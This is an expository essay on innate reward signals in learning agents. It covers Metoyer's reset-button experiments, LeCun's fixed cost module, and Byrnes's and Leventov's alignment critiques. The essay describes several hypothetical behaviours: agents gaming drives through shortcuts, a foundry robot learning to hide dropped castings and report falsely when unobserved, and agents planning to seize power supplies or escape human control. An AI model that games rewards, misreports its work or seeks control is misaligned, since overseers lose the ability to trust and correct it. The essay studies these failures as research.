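These results are weak evidence for the paper's main claim, that an internally modulated reward makes agents adapt faster. Cos and colleagues tested one reward formula in three worlds and ran no agent with a fixed reward for comparison. Their argument against fixed rewards relies on an imagined "compulsive glutton" that keeps eating when full, and they concede that agents can learn adaptive behaviour from a fixed reward.

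### Letting evolution choose the reward

A designer who doesn't know which reward to build in can search for one. In *Valency for Adaptive Homeostatic Agents*, Damoulas, Cos-Aguilera and colleagues (2005) used simulated evolution to decide what agents found rewarding, and the agents learned during their lives which actions brought that reward. Each agent had one or two internal levels, which ran in ten steps from 0.1 to a target of 1.0. Each action raised a level by 0.1, lowered it by 0.1 or left it unchanged, and the levels also decayed over time.

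In one design, an agent's genes listed the reward for each possible change of level. In a variant, the genes set the weights of a small neural network that computed the reward. Both kinds of agent then used Q-learning for at least 10,000 cycles to learn which actions brought reward. For comparison, Damoulas and colleagues also evolved the action values directly in agents that did not learn. At the end, every agent started from its lowest level and scored points for reaching the target and staying there.

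With one drive and a stable world, all three designs produced perfect agents, though the two that could learn needed fewer generations. With two drives, evolution alone had not produced an agent that always chose the best action after 50,000 generations. The gap widened when the researchers inverted the effect of every action at each new generation, so an action that had filled a level now drained it. Both populations of learners adapted, while the scores of the population without learning stayed low and erratic. Even when the inversion came only once every 600 generations, that population's scores dropped suddenly each time.

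The learners coped with the inversion because their genes rewarded a fuller level whichever action had caused it, and that reward was still right afterwards. In the other population the genes favoured particular actions, so the inversion could make the same genes fatal. This supports building in an innate reward signal rather than fixed preferences for actions. It does not show that such a signal works better than an inherited starting estimate, because Damoulas and colleagues did not test agents that inherited action values and then learned. Their learners also never had to overcome a false dislike, because each began life with every action value set to 1 and the world changed only between lifetimes.

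Evolution can also leave a faulty signal in place. Damoulas and colleagues discuss an earlier simulation by Ackley and Littman in which agents evolved an inborn ability to evade carnivores. Because they did not need to learn this, a badly adapted learning system did not harm them, and selection did not remove it.

### Drives that change with experience or with age

Some designs let the strength of a drive vary over an agent's life. Konidaris and Barto (2006), in *An Adaptive Robot Motivational System*, built a robot whose drives changed priority with experience. According to Cos and colleagues, a drive gained weight when the resource that satisfied it was scarce. Coninx, Guillot and Girard (2008), in *Adaptive motivation in a biomimetic action selection mechanism*, added a similar adaptive system to a model of the basal ganglia, brain structures that help select actions. They found that a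 robot's earlier adaptation strongly affected its choice between two resources when one was more abundant than the other. Two robots of the same design, equally hungry and in the same place, could therefore choose differently. This comes close to revision by learning, because experience changes how much an innate need counts. But the designer still fixes the list of needs and the rule by which their weights change.

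Reward weights can also change on a schedule. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (June 2026) evolved a schedule for three built-in rewards. It consists of 15 numbers, one weight for each reward at each of five evenly spaced points in training. The agent receives the agency reward whenever an action changes its position, its direction or what it is carrying. It receives the novelty reward for reaching a situation, but less with each visit. The reactivity reward is larger the closer the agent is to its goal. None of these is a hunger-like drive, because none has a target at which the agent is satisfied.

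Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba tried four evolutionary algorithms. For each candidate schedule, a new agent trained from scratch on a puzzle in a small grid world, and its score on the task alone decided whether the schedule survived. The best schedule from each algorithm then went through ten new training runs. In a puzzle where the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a square, the four schedules earned average returns of 0.672 to 0.744, against 0.668 for agents trained on the task reward alone. In a puzzle with three rooms, one schedule scored 0.902, against 0.871 for the task reward alone, and another scored 0.755. The other two each scored 0.266 because seven of their ten runs failed completely.

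These gains are small compared with the variation between runs, and Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba did not test them for significance. On the three-room puzzle, the search never improved on its first batch of candidates. The hand-made schedules failed more clearly. One that kept the weights equal throughout scored zero on both puzzles, and so did one that copied human development by moving from agency to novelty to reactivity. All the evolved schedules began by weighting novelty most heavily.

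On such a schedule, an agent's drive weights depend only on the step count, so it loses its taste for novelty whatever happens to it. If one agent solves the puzzle early in training and another never does, both still have the same drive weights after a million steps. The innate valences do change, so this is revision in one sense, but the evolutionary search set the changes in advance, and maturation is a better name for it. An engineer can distinguish maturation from learning by comparing agents of the same age with different histories. Konidaris and Barto's robots could differ in their drive weights at the same age, but agents on the same evolved schedule can't.

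### A button that empties every need

A drive with a target seems hard to abuse, because an agent can relieve only as much hunger as it has. Metoyer (2026) tested this in *Satisfied, Not Solving* by giving agents an action that set all their needs to zero, like a pill that removes hunger without providing food.

The agents had needs to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew a little on every step. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at 0.75. Pressing the button at the start of an episode cut the drive to zero and gave a reward of 0.75. If the needs then grew to 0.1 each, the agent lost 0.03 as they grew, and the next press only gave the 0.03 back. An agent could not gain more than 0.75 from its drives in one episode, however often it pressed the button.

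The task was a puzzle in which the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, for a reward of up to 1. In all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, an agent could press the button once or twice and still solve the puzzle, for a total return of at least 1.46. An agent that ignored the task could get no more than 0.75, so giving up was not the best strategy.

The agents learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method. Without the button, 71 of 80 runs learned to solve the puzzle, but only 2 did when it was present. On a second puzzle, the button reduced the count from 20 of 20 to none. The drives were useful without the button. At one setting, all 20 runs with drives solved the first puzzle, compared with 11 of 20 on the task reward alone. With the button added, only 1 of the 20 runs with drives solved it.

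The agents' behavior doesn't fit the interpretation that they became addicted to the button. Their choices stayed close to random to the end of training. They pressed the button less often than an agent choosing uniformly among its seven actions would have at two of the four settings, and more often at the other two. Nearly all of them reached the goal by chance early in training, at a median of about 27,000 steps out of two million. Of the 77 runs that found the goal and later failed, only 7 had begun to learn how to reach it. Metoyer summarizes the result as a failure of PPO to learn the task.

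Metoyer did not test an explanation but suggests that an agent acting almost at random hits the button so often that its needs stay low and it collects nearly all of the 0.75. The frequent small rewards for relief would then drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. In replays, the trained agents did collect 93% to 96% of the maximum from their drives.

Penalizing each button press solved the problem when the penalty was large enough. A penalty of 0.01 raised the number of successful runs only from 1 of 20 to 3, but with a penalty of 0.1 all 20 succeeded. Metoyer had predicted that agents would keep pressing at 0.1 and that about 3 runs would succeed. This was one of 9 failed hypotheses out of 23.

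Agents could also relieve a need without serving its purpose when they had no button to press. When the needs refilled quickly, by a thirtieth on each step, 18 of 20 agents in the first puzzle repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up, which relieved one need while the others stayed high. No agents did this when the needs refilled slowly. The agents lost reward overall through this habit, and it did not last in the second puzzle.

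### Searching for drives that work better

The drives in that study came from one person's judgment. In a follow-up, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) asked whether drives found by a search would hold up better. Before any search began, Metoyer published the protocol, statistical tests and predictions with a public timestamp.

The search covered four needs, tied to seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it and opening or closing a door or box. Each need had a weight, an amount of relief per event and a rate of refilling, for a total of twelve numbers. Weights could be negative, so the search could make any of these events unpleasant. One method, CMA-ES, used the results of each batch of candidates to choose the next, while the other drew candidates at random. Each method tried 120 sets of drives on two puzzles, and Metoyer retested the best three from each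 before choosing a winner.

The two winners then competed with three alternatives on both training puzzles and on a third, KeyCorridorS3R2, that the search had never used. The scores are average success rates over the whole of training, from 20 runs each:

| Reward | KeyCorridorS3R2 (new) | DoorKey-8x8 | UnlockPickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives chosen by CMA-ES | 0.457 | 0.837 | 0.349 |
| Drives chosen by random search | 0.298 | 0.867 | 0.294 |
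| Task reward only | 0.004 | 0.286 | 0.003 |
| Bonus for novelty | 0.064 | 0.603 | 0.006 |
| Earlier hand-designed drives | 0.768 | 0.903 | 0.073 |

Metoyer had predicted that the CMA-ES drives would beat the random-search drives, the task reward and the novelty bonus on all three puzzles. Seven of the nine comparisons came out as predicted, including all three on the new puzzle. The two exceptions were the comparisons with the random-search drives on the training puzzles. The hand-designed drives did best on the new puzzle, solving it in all 20 runs compared with 4 for the CMA-ES drives, but they had an advantage there because Metoyer had set them to respond only to keys and the locked door. On UnlockPickup, where the hand-designed drives responded to any pickup or door, the CMA-ES drives did much better than they did.

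The two winning sets of drives assign opposite values to dropping things. In the CMA-ES set, dropping has the largest weight of the four events, so the agent gets a large reward for the first drop of each episode. In the random-search set, dropping brings a tiny penalty. Both sets helped agents about equally on the training puzzles, so success there is little evidence that a particular innate valence is the right one.

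Metoyer then trained 20 new agents with the CMA-ES drives on DoorKey-8x8 and gave them a free reset button, which had not existed during the search. Metoyer had predicted in the protocol that learning would collapse if resetting the needs at the start of an episode gave a positive reward. The reward was 0.64, and learning did collapse. The average score fell from 0.829 without the button to 0.136 with it, and the number of successful runs fell from 20 to 4. Agents trained on the task reward alone scored higher, at 0.286, but that comparison used different random seeds and Metoyer had not registered a test for it.

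The agents with the button collected an average of 0.637 per episode from their drives, almost exactly the maximum, while the agents that solved the puzzle collected 0.592. Late in training, the agents with the button pressed it on 7.9% of steps, again less often than chance. As with Ackley and Littman's agents, the search had removed only the faults that lowered scores during the search.

Nothing in these runs altered the drives. The formula rewarded relief from the first step to the last, and by its measure the agents with the button did well. This makes the failure harder to notice than an override. A foundry robot that works beside the furnace for the sake of its castings still receives the heat penalty, so an engineer who reads the signal can see the conflict. In Metoyer's first study, the trained agents' average drive was under 0.05, compared with 0.75 at the start, yet they opened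 the door in only about one episode in six. The Darwin robots' taste signal could mislead similarly if its contacts corroded, but that damage would come from outside, whereas these agents reset their needs by their own actions.

The results are weaker evidence about reward hacking by very capable agents, since a perfect learner would have pressed the button once or twice and then solved the puzzle. They show that a designer can make an innate signal permanent, limit the reward it gives and make the intended behaviour the best one available, and still get agents that never learn that behaviour. Metoyer recommends including resets and other foreseeable shortcuts in the environments where a search selects the agents' drives. Both this and penalising button presses would still require the designer to foresee the shortcuts.

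## LeCun's proposal for a cost module that never learns

Metoyer's agents failed at their task even though their drives never changed. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, wants to build far more capable agents with the same kind of fixed drives. His position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), proposes an agent in which one small module computes how bad each situation is and never learns, while most of the rest of the agent does. The paper reports no experiments, and LeCun expected that getting such an agent to work would probably take many years.

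### Planning by predicted discomfort

The agent's perception module turns camera images and other sensor readings into a list of numbers, called the state, that summarizes the situation. The world model predicts how an action would change the state. The cost module turns any state, real or predicted, into a single number that LeCun calls energy and describes as discomfort. High energy corresponds to pain, and low or negative energy to pleasure.

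To plan, the agent's actor module proposes a series of actions, such as rolling down the corridor, lifting a casting and rolling back. The world model predicts the state after each action, and the cost module adds up the discomfort in those states. The actor then adjusts the actions to reduce the total. The agent carries out only the first action or two, looks at the result and plans again.

Most reinforcement learners have to take an action to find out what reward it brings, but LeCun's agent can apply its cost function to situations it has only imagined. This makes the avoidance trap less severe. If the robot's built-in cost concerns a hot battery, its world model could predict that an insulated battery will stay cool beside the furnace, without the robot having to go there.

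The cost module has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + …

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + …

IC is the hard-wired intrinsic cost, and each of its terms represents one drive. TC is the trainable critic. Another module, the configurator, sets the weights u and v and prepares the agent for each task.

For a robot, LeCun suggests drives that respond to excessive force, dangerous heat, chemicals or electricity, high power consumption and a low battery. A legged robot might feel "good" when it stands up. Other drives would make the agent curious, make it enjoy human company, praise and the sight of people's joy, and make it dislike wielding a dangerous tool or seeing people in pain.

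### Why the module must not learn

LeCun says the intrinsic cost must be closed to learning, and to modification from outside, to prevent "behavioral collapse or an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". He doesn't explain the collapse, but it would likely happen because everything the agent does serves to lower the number the cost function produces. If learning could also change the function, the quickest way to lower the number would be to make the function return zero for everything. The agent would then have no discomfort to reduce, and so no reason to act.

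LeCun wants built-in objectives rather than built-in behaviours because a fixed behaviour fails when conditions change, whereas an agent with an objective can look for another way to meet it. The learners of Damoulas and colleagues coped when every action reversed its effect, which supports this on a small scale. The ban on outside modification is harder to defend because, taken literally, it would stop the foundry's owner from removing a heat penalty that no longer protects anything.

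LeCun has kept to the idea since. In slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) presented the same modules under the name "objective-driven AI". At the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology* session in January 2025, he said that users can undo a language model's safety training by taking the model outside the domain of that training. He said objective-driven systems would have hard-wired guardrails that no prompt could remove.

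In August 2025 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton called for machines with something like a mother's instincts, and LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of his own proposal. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, LeCun named submission to humans and empathy as the two essential guardrails and called such hard-wired objectives the AI equivalent of instincts or drives. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* also lists some of his simpler rules, such as not swinging an arm near people, especially when holding a kitchen knife.

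LeCun's 2025 version of the proposal is stricter than the one in his 2022 paper. The paper's formula adds all the terms together, so a large enough gain can outweigh any penalty, as when a gain of 6 elsewhere outweighs a penalty of 5 for endangering someone. In 2025 he described agents that can act only toward the objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. Such an agent would reject any plan that broke a guardrail, however much the plan gained, but it would still need to recognize that the plan broke one.

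LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026), the company is building world models that choose actions by their predicted consequences. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun blamed leaky test environments for recent incidents in which AI agents got out of control, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. He said the agents had done exactly what people asked of them. If he is right, the incidents are also a warning about his own design, because the safety of an agent that faithfully pursues its objectives depends entirely on its guardrails.

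### How the effect of a fixed cost can change

The agent's likes and dislikes can change while the intrinsic cost stays the same, most commonly because the critic learns. The agent's memory stores each state with the time and the intrinsic cost. In training, the critic adjusts its prediction for an old state toward the cost recorded some time later.

The total cost is the sum of its two parts, so a critic that predicts enough praise for a delivery can outweigh the built-in drive to avoid heat. The memory also stores states that the agent only imagined while planning, so the critic can learn a like or dislike from events that never happened.

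The configurator can change a drive's effect more directly by changing its weight. If it lowers the weight on the fire penalty from 1 to 0.1, a penalty of 0.9 becomes 0.09. LeCun suggests that the configurator should adjust the intrinsic cost only through simple weights, because more complex adjustment might make the basic drives hard to control, including those that serve as safety guardrails. But he sets no minimum weight, so the configurator could still set a drive's weight to zero.

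LeCun calls the configurator the most mysterious of the modules and leaves open how it would learn its job. If its training favoured low total discomfort, it could easily succeed by turning down the weights, and the agent would collapse after all. Engineers could prevent this by setting a minimum for the guardrails' weights.

Planning is slow, so in LeCun's proposal the agent trains a fast policy to copy the actions that planning produced. Once an action becomes a habit in this way, the policy chooses it directly from the state, without using the world model or the cost module. A robot that practised a route past the furnace while the heat weight was low could keep using that route after the weight went back up, until it planned the route again.

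Perception is the most difficult case, because the intrinsic cost doesn't read the world directly. It reads the state, and the agent learns how to produce the state. Suppose the state has two numbers and the intrinsic cost multiplies them by the fixed weights (1, 0), so that it counts the first number and ignores the second. When the agent leaves the factory, its encoder, the learned part of perception that produces the state, turns the sight of a fire into (0.9, 0.1):

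cost = 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9

After some months of further learning, the encoder turns the same sight into (0.2, 0.8):

cost = 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.2

The cost module's weights haven't changed, and the agent has learned nothing that suggests fire is safe, but fire's badness score has fallen by more than three quarters. If the new encoder happens to map an orange curtain to (0.9, 0.1), the robot will avoid curtains.

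Nothing in the encoder's training prevents this. As LeCun explained again in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), the agent learns the encoder together with the predictor, the part that forecasts the next state. Training pushes the encoder to keep as much information as it can while leaving out what the predictor can't forecast, but it doesn't matter which number carries which information. An encoder that swapped the two numbers everywhere, with a predictor to match, would do equally well in training.

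The drift might even tend to reduce the agent's discomfort. LeCun points out that the agent can pass the gradient of the cost back through the perception module to train it. This gradient shows how to change each number to reduce discomfort, so an encoder that learned from it could come to represent fires as something milder.

Byrnes (2023) criticized the design in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. In the discussion below the post, he asked how a fixed module could read variables that keep changing. This problem is a version of Rohde and Di Paolo's semantic drift, except that the agent's perception changes instead of its movements.

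Engineers could freeze the encoder, but then the agent could not learn to recognize anything new. For heat, a better remedy is to tie the drive to an instrument, as in Darwin V, where taste was tied to conductivity. A thermometer can't measure an imagined furnace, so the agent would still have to predict readings when planning, but every real reading would correct its predictions. For a different purpose, LeCun suggests giving the world model extra outputs that learn to predict quantities known to matter. A temperature output of this kind would keep its meaning as long as the thermometer worked. The same remedy is not available for human joy, because no instrument measures joy the way a thermometer measures heat.

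### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes argues that some of the drives LeCun proposes would turn a capable agent against human control, and that the drives meant to make it kind probably wouldn't work.

The first argument concerns hunger, pain and curiosity. If an agent dislikes a low battery and works out that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to persuade them to, or to get into a position where it can recharge without permission. An agent that dislikes pain has a similar reason to keep people from being able to hurt it, and a curious one has a reason to secure its own supply of new things to explore.

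Byrnes considers dropping these three drives but doubts that it would help. Curiosity may be essential for the agent to learn at all, and useful goals such as designing a better solar cell also give an agent reasons to want control. He also thinks that treating the agent well would not be enough to make it kind, because sociopaths feel hunger and pain too and don't become kind when treated kindly. In his view, the agent would need a separate drive for kindness.

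The strength of this argument depends on how far ahead the agent plans. A foundry robot that plans ten seconds ahead will go to its charger when its battery runs low, but it gains nothing from planning to secure its power supply. If it plans a year ahead, it can benefit from securing that supply even while the battery is full.

For the second argument, Byrnes had to fill in what LeCun left vague, and he says he may have guessed wrong. In his reconstruction, engineers record video from a robot moving at random and pay people to score each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether people nearby feel joy, whether the robot is in human company, whether someone is praising it and whether someone is in pain. The engineers combine the scores, with pain counting negatively, and train a neural network to predict the result from any frame. Then they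 freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost.

Byrnes imagines an agent that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin drips so that they thank it over and over. The detector might give this scene the highest scores for company, interaction, joy and praise, and detect no pain. He adds that the agent would not necessarily want to do this, for much the same reason that he isn't trying to get heroin himself.

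People who have never taken heroin can't run their brain's reward system on an imagined dose, but LeCun's agent can apply its intrinsic cost to any state that its world model predicts. A state could therefore attract the agent before it had experienced anything like it.

The detector has to generalize from its labelled frames to situations the agent meets later, which may look nothing like them. The critic then has to generalize from the costs the agent has experienced to plans unlike any it has tried. LeCun's design makes the critic's task somewhat easier than Byrnes allows, because the intrinsic cost scores the predicted states directly and the agent needs the critic mainly to estimate costs beyond them. But this requires the world model to predict unfamiliar situations correctly.

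The agent's own search puts pressure on both kinds of generalization. In one of Byrnes's examples, an agent enjoys films of happy people because they set off its detector. It starts making its own films and discovers that certain odd textures score higher than any real face. Suppose the detector wildly overrates one plan in a million. An agent that compares a thousand plans before each decision will find such a plan about once in a thousand decisions and pick it because it scores best. An agent that compares ten million will find one nearly every time.

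The same flaw in a discomfort detector does more damage in a more capable agent. LeCun's actor may not have to find the flaw by chance, because it can follow the gradient of the cost toward lower discomfort. Researchers use the same technique to make images that fool neural networks. If the detector never learns, the agent's experience can't repair the flaw.

In the discussion, Byrnes says the design will "almost definitely" lead to AIs that want to kill people. His argument supports the weaker conclusion that nobody could predict such an agent's motives and that the paper gives no reason to expect good ones. He also claims, more modestly, that nobody has yet written an intrinsic cost that would give strong grounds for trusting a highly capable agent. The paper contains no formula for empathy that would count against this.

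LeCun's hard-wired guardrails would stop a user from talking the agent out of its rules, but they wouldn't stop the agent from finding a plan that its own detector misjudges. The simple rules may hold up well, since a robot can measure its distance from a person, but empathy and submission to humans need something like Byrnes's detector. LeCun's own comparison with parental instinct illustrates the problem. He notes that the instinct also leads people to nurture helpless animals of species they might otherwise eat, and it didn't evolve for that purpose.

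### Slower learning and extra modules

One commenter objected that the intrinsic cost would read the agent's internal state, not raw video. Byrnes accepted that this might help the detector generalize but thought it would make the labelling harder. If the agent sees someone who is physically comfortable but distressed, the right label depends on whether its internal state represents the comfort or the distress, and people can't easily tell which.

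Roman Leventov, another commenter, questioned the term "immutable." In his view, the module still learns, only very slowly, because engineers replace it between versions. He suggested they could also slow the world model's learning, so that the critic, the engineers' tools for reading the agent's internal states and people's understanding of the system could keep up.

Regular checks are the best available answer to the encoder problem. If the cost of fire fell steadily from 0.9 to 0.2 over a thousand updates, engineers who checked it every hundred updates would notice after a drop of about 0.07. They could then adjust the intrinsic cost to fit the new encoder. That would be a revision by the agent's designers, like the changes Kelley's team made to ICOM's emotion matrix.

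Leventov suggests that the upper levels of the world model might have to stay nearly unchanged for five years at a time, because people need that long to get used to a new kind of mind. This would give up much of the learning that the architecture is meant to provide. Slower learning also does not correct a detector that was wrong from the start or stop an agent from seeking control of its power supply.

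Leventov (2023), in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposes changes to the design. H-JEPA is LeCun's name for a world model that predicts at several levels of detail. Leventov would add an "Altruism Controller" that tracks how much the agent's social and self-interested drives usually contribute to its plans. Self-interest would normally dominate when a robot opens a cupboard to find a knife, and social drives would normally dominate when it plans its day among people. If battery charge suddenly became the main reason for choosing a plan for the day, the controller would make the agent think again at a higher level or reconfigure itself.

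The controller addresses Byrnes's first argument, since a plan to seize a power supply would probably trigger it. It would not catch the heroin ward plan, because the social drives supply nearly all of that plan's appeal, and the controller treats that as healthy.

Leventov suggests addressing that problem with further critic modules that judge whether a plan is sound in terms of ethics, science, psychology and other disciplines. He admits that people disagree about these subjects and that he isn't sure such modules can learn them. Byrnes replied that even if only one opinionated person's judgment mattered, he would have no idea what code to write. The extra modules would also have to evaluate unfamiliar plans based on what they had learned, so the agent's search would tend to find plans they misjudge, as it does with the detector. A bad plan would be less likely to get past several modules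 with different flaws than past one, but Leventov doesn't claim that they would be safe.

Leventov also points out that humans haven't solved the problem. Social media, pornography and cults exploit drives that evolved before any of them existed. He doubts there is an easy fix within the individual, whether person or machine, and would rely partly on laws and incentives to keep both in check. He concedes that a robot able to tamper with itself could alter the controller and the "immutable" intrinsic cost as well.

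## Byrnes's question of when an agent's desires should stop updating

LeCun's design keeps the intrinsic cost fixed and lets the critic learn for as long as the agent runs. Steven Byrnes, who criticized the fixed part in 2023, has since asked whether the learned part should stop learning at some point. If desires keep updating on a flawed reward, they pick up its flaws, but if they stop, they stay the same while the agent's understanding of the world keeps changing.

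Byrnes writes about brain-like AGI, meaning an AGI that works by the same kinds of algorithm as the human brain. Nobody has built one. His argument is theoretical and draws on learning algorithms, neuroscience and everyday human behaviour. Neither he nor his critics have tested it on a working system.

### One algorithm for facts and one for desires

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, as Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains. The learning subsystem starts with random settings and adjusts them through experience. The steering subsystem, which is mostly hardwired, sets the goals and sends the reward signals that shape this learning. A programmer who copied this design would write a fixed reward function in place of the steering subsystem, as an innate signal like the foundry robot's penalty for heat.

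The learning part runs two algorithms, which the introduction to Byrnes's *Valence series* illustrates with a ball. Someone who expects the ball to bounce and sees that it doesn't learns a fact, and will not expect a bounce next time. Someone who drops it on their foot, and it really hurts, learns an aversion, and will think it a bad idea to do that again. New facts can change what a person does without changing what the person wants, as in Rigoli's example of the emptied fridge.

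The algorithm for desires adjusts valence, the brain's snap reaction to a thought. If the thought of opening the window has positive valence, it stays in mind and may lead to action; if negative, the brain drops it and comes up with another. Valence belongs to the thought rather than to the action. Going to the gym may appeal to someone who thinks of it as keeping a New Year's resolution, but not when the same person thinks of the noise, the cold and the smell. An agent can therefore come to want something just by thinking about it differently.

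In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes rules out switching off the algorithm that learns facts, because an AGI has to keep learning how the world works to get anything important done. He finds it less crazy to switch off the algorithm that fits desires to reward, at least in some situations. The agent might lose some ability, since that algorithm also builds habits, but it could still make plans to satisfy its existing desires.

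### Fitting the reward too well

Over-sculpting is Byrnes's term for desires coming to match the reward function too closely. Suppose the foundry robot has to report every casting it drops. Reporting a drop earns a reward of 0, reporting a clean shift earns 1, and a clean report that the foreman finds is false earns −4. For the first few weeks the foreman inspects the floor after every shift, and the robot comes to rate hiding a drop at −4.

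Then the foreman stops inspecting after the night shift. One night the robot overlooks a dropped casting, reports a clean shift and finds the casting afterwards, so it has received a reward of 1 for a false report. With a learning rate of 0.1, its rating of hiding a drop at night rises from −4 to −3.5. After 16 such accidents the rating is above zero, and the robot prefers hiding a drop at night to admitting it.

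The critic became more accurate at every step, because the reward function does give a reward of 1 for a false report that nobody discovers. *The alignment problem*, a chapter in Byrnes's introductory series, separates whether the reward function matches the designer's intentions from whether the agent's desires match the reward function. Better learning improves only the match between the agent's desires and the reward function.

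The engineer could try to write a better reward function. Byrnes invites anyone to write code that would give an AI the overall goal of supporting human well-being, and promises to explain how the AI could game it. He also writes that "the river wants to flow into the sea", meaning that he expects a learning algorithm to get around obstacles its designers put in its way.

### Stopping too soon

If the engineer had switched off the updates to the robot's desires before the foreman changed the inspections, the rating would have stayed at −4. Byrnes proposed something like this in 2023. Engineers would look for a concept such as "human flourishing" inside the AGI, edit the critic so that the agent desires it very strongly, and then make sure that this desire never fades and no other desire becomes comparably strong. The AI researcher John Wentworth had suggested something similar the year before.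 Byrnes has since grown more pessimistic about the idea and calls the general failure under-sculpting.

If updates stop, an agent's desires depend on which experiences came first. Suppose two identical robots can work in the workshop or the yard, and every visit to either place gives a reward of 1. Both robots start with estimates of 0 for each place and a learning rate of 0.1. Before the engineer stops the updates, one robot makes 20 visits to the workshop and two to the yard, and the other does the reverse. The first ends with estimates of about 0.88 for the workshop and 0.19 for the yard, and the second ends with the opposite. From then on, the first prefers the workshop and the second prefers the yard, though the reward function treats both places the same. If visits to the yard later give a reward of 3, the first robot will still prefer the workshop.

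Byrnes regards this as the minor problem, because engineers could still make some guesses about what such an agent will want. When an agent's desires match its reward function, they can read the function and work out in advance which strategies score highly, but if updating stops partway, they would also need to know the agent's history, and perhaps even the random numbers used in its training.

There is disagreement over how much people's desires depend on the order of their experiences. One commenter suggested treating the reward function as the starting point for an upbringing, in which people teach an AI as they raise children. Byrnes replied that no training environment could make up for a bad enough reward function, and that animals mostly keep relearning what they want. For example, a mouse that has learned to like the smell of cheese because eating cheese follows it will generally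 unlearn this quickly if the connection disappears. He also points out that identical twins have remarkably similar personalities, and are about as similar when raised by different families in the same country as when raised together. Rigoli's evidence that people mostly keep the ethical values of their youth seems to suggest that order does matter, but those values might also last because a person's innate drives and surroundings stay much the same.

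For Byrnes, the major problem is that the agent's concepts keep changing after its desires stop updating. People want an AGI to desire things like helpfulness or human flourishing, and he describes such concepts as fuzzy bundles of associations that shift as the agent learns more.

Suppose that an AGI judges flourishing by how content, healthy, free and well informed a person is, with equal weight on each. An ordinary person scores 0.5, 0.7, 1 and 0.8, for an average of 0.75. Someone on a drug that makes people perfectly content and healthy but neither free nor informed scores 1, 1, 0 and 0, for an average of 0.5. The engineers give flourishing a fixed value of 10, so the ordinary life is worth 7.5 to the AGI and the drugged one 5. The AGI then reads a lot about medicine, and its concept of flourishing shifts until contentment and health have a weight of 0.4 each and the other two 0.1 each.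 The ordinary life is now worth 6.6 and the drugged one 8. The engineers' value of 10 hasn't changed, but the AGI has become willing to drug people. LeCun's agent has the same weakness if its encoder changes while its cost module stays fixed.

Byrnes says that a person who met such a case would think about it from several sides, consult their social instincts each time, and settle on a feeling. An AGI without those instincts would have nothing comparable to consult. It might form a preference almost at random, dislike every option and do nothing, or replace its old concept with new ones that start out neutral and so become indifferent to people. He thinks designers underestimate the danger because "flourishing" is largely a synonym for "good". They use all of their own moral judgment to decide whether something counts as flourishing, so the concept seems to them to carry over well to any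 new case.

Several commenters thought this too gloomy. One said that language models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases, and that the commenter would rather have a being with Claude's morality in charge of the world than a randomly chosen human. Another guessed that Claude's judgments were closer than most people's to those Byrnes would reach after a day's reflection. Byrnes agreed that language models as people use them today are basically fine, mainly, he thinks, because they learn by imitating human writing. He expects AGI to learn mostly or entirely by reinforcement, without this advantage. He also admitted that he might have been thinking about the "flourishing" illusion "kinda wrong". Language models show that a machine can extend fuzzy human concepts to many new cases, but neither side has evidence on whether it can do so without human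 writing to imitate.

Another option would be to give the AGI only desires that stay precise however its concepts change. Byrnes doesn't think research into this is obviously doomed, but he knows of no concept that is precise in every future the AGI might bring about, safe for a powerful agent to pursue single-mindedly, and useful for protecting the world from other AIs.

Another commenter objected that the names "over-sculpting" and "under-sculpting" imply there is a right amount in between, when an agent can have both problems at once. For example, the foundry robot could come to want to hide its drops in the weeks before the engineer stops the updates, then keep that desire while its idea of a "drop" slowly changes.

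### Why a global stop is too crude

Stopping all updates to an agent's desires at a set time resembles early stopping, a standard technique in machine learning. A model usually learns the broad pattern in its data before the random noise, so engineers stop training in between. For this to work on desires, an agent would have to learn what its designers intended before it learned the flaws in the reward function.

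Byrnes doubts that it would. "Don't be misleading" is not obviously simpler to learn than "don't get caught being misleading", since both require the agent to keep track of what the other person believes. He is fairly sure that an agent would learn the second first, because people visibly get annoyed when they catch the agent misleading them. In the foundry, the foreman caught every false report in the first few weeks, so the robot's −4 may have been a dislike of the foreman's anger all along. In that case, the robot would have hidden drops from the first unsupervised night, even if the engineer had stopped the updates weeks earlier.

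Byrnes therefore prefers to stop only some updates. In the plan with the implanted desire, the agent could keep acquiring new desires as long as none grew strong enough to compete with the implanted one. An agent that blocked updates to its own desires would probably also block only certain kinds. Human compassion, as Byrnes explains it, also involves blocking only some updates.

### Compassion for people who are not there

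Byrnes imagines that Omega, an all-powerful being, offers him a new deal every day. On the first day, pressing a button would spare 100,000 people HIV, but a speck of dust would slightly annoy a humanlike alien too far away ever to affect him. He presses it. The deals get worse, until by the tenth day the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens and get his spouse a small bubble tea. He refuses, though nobody would ever know.

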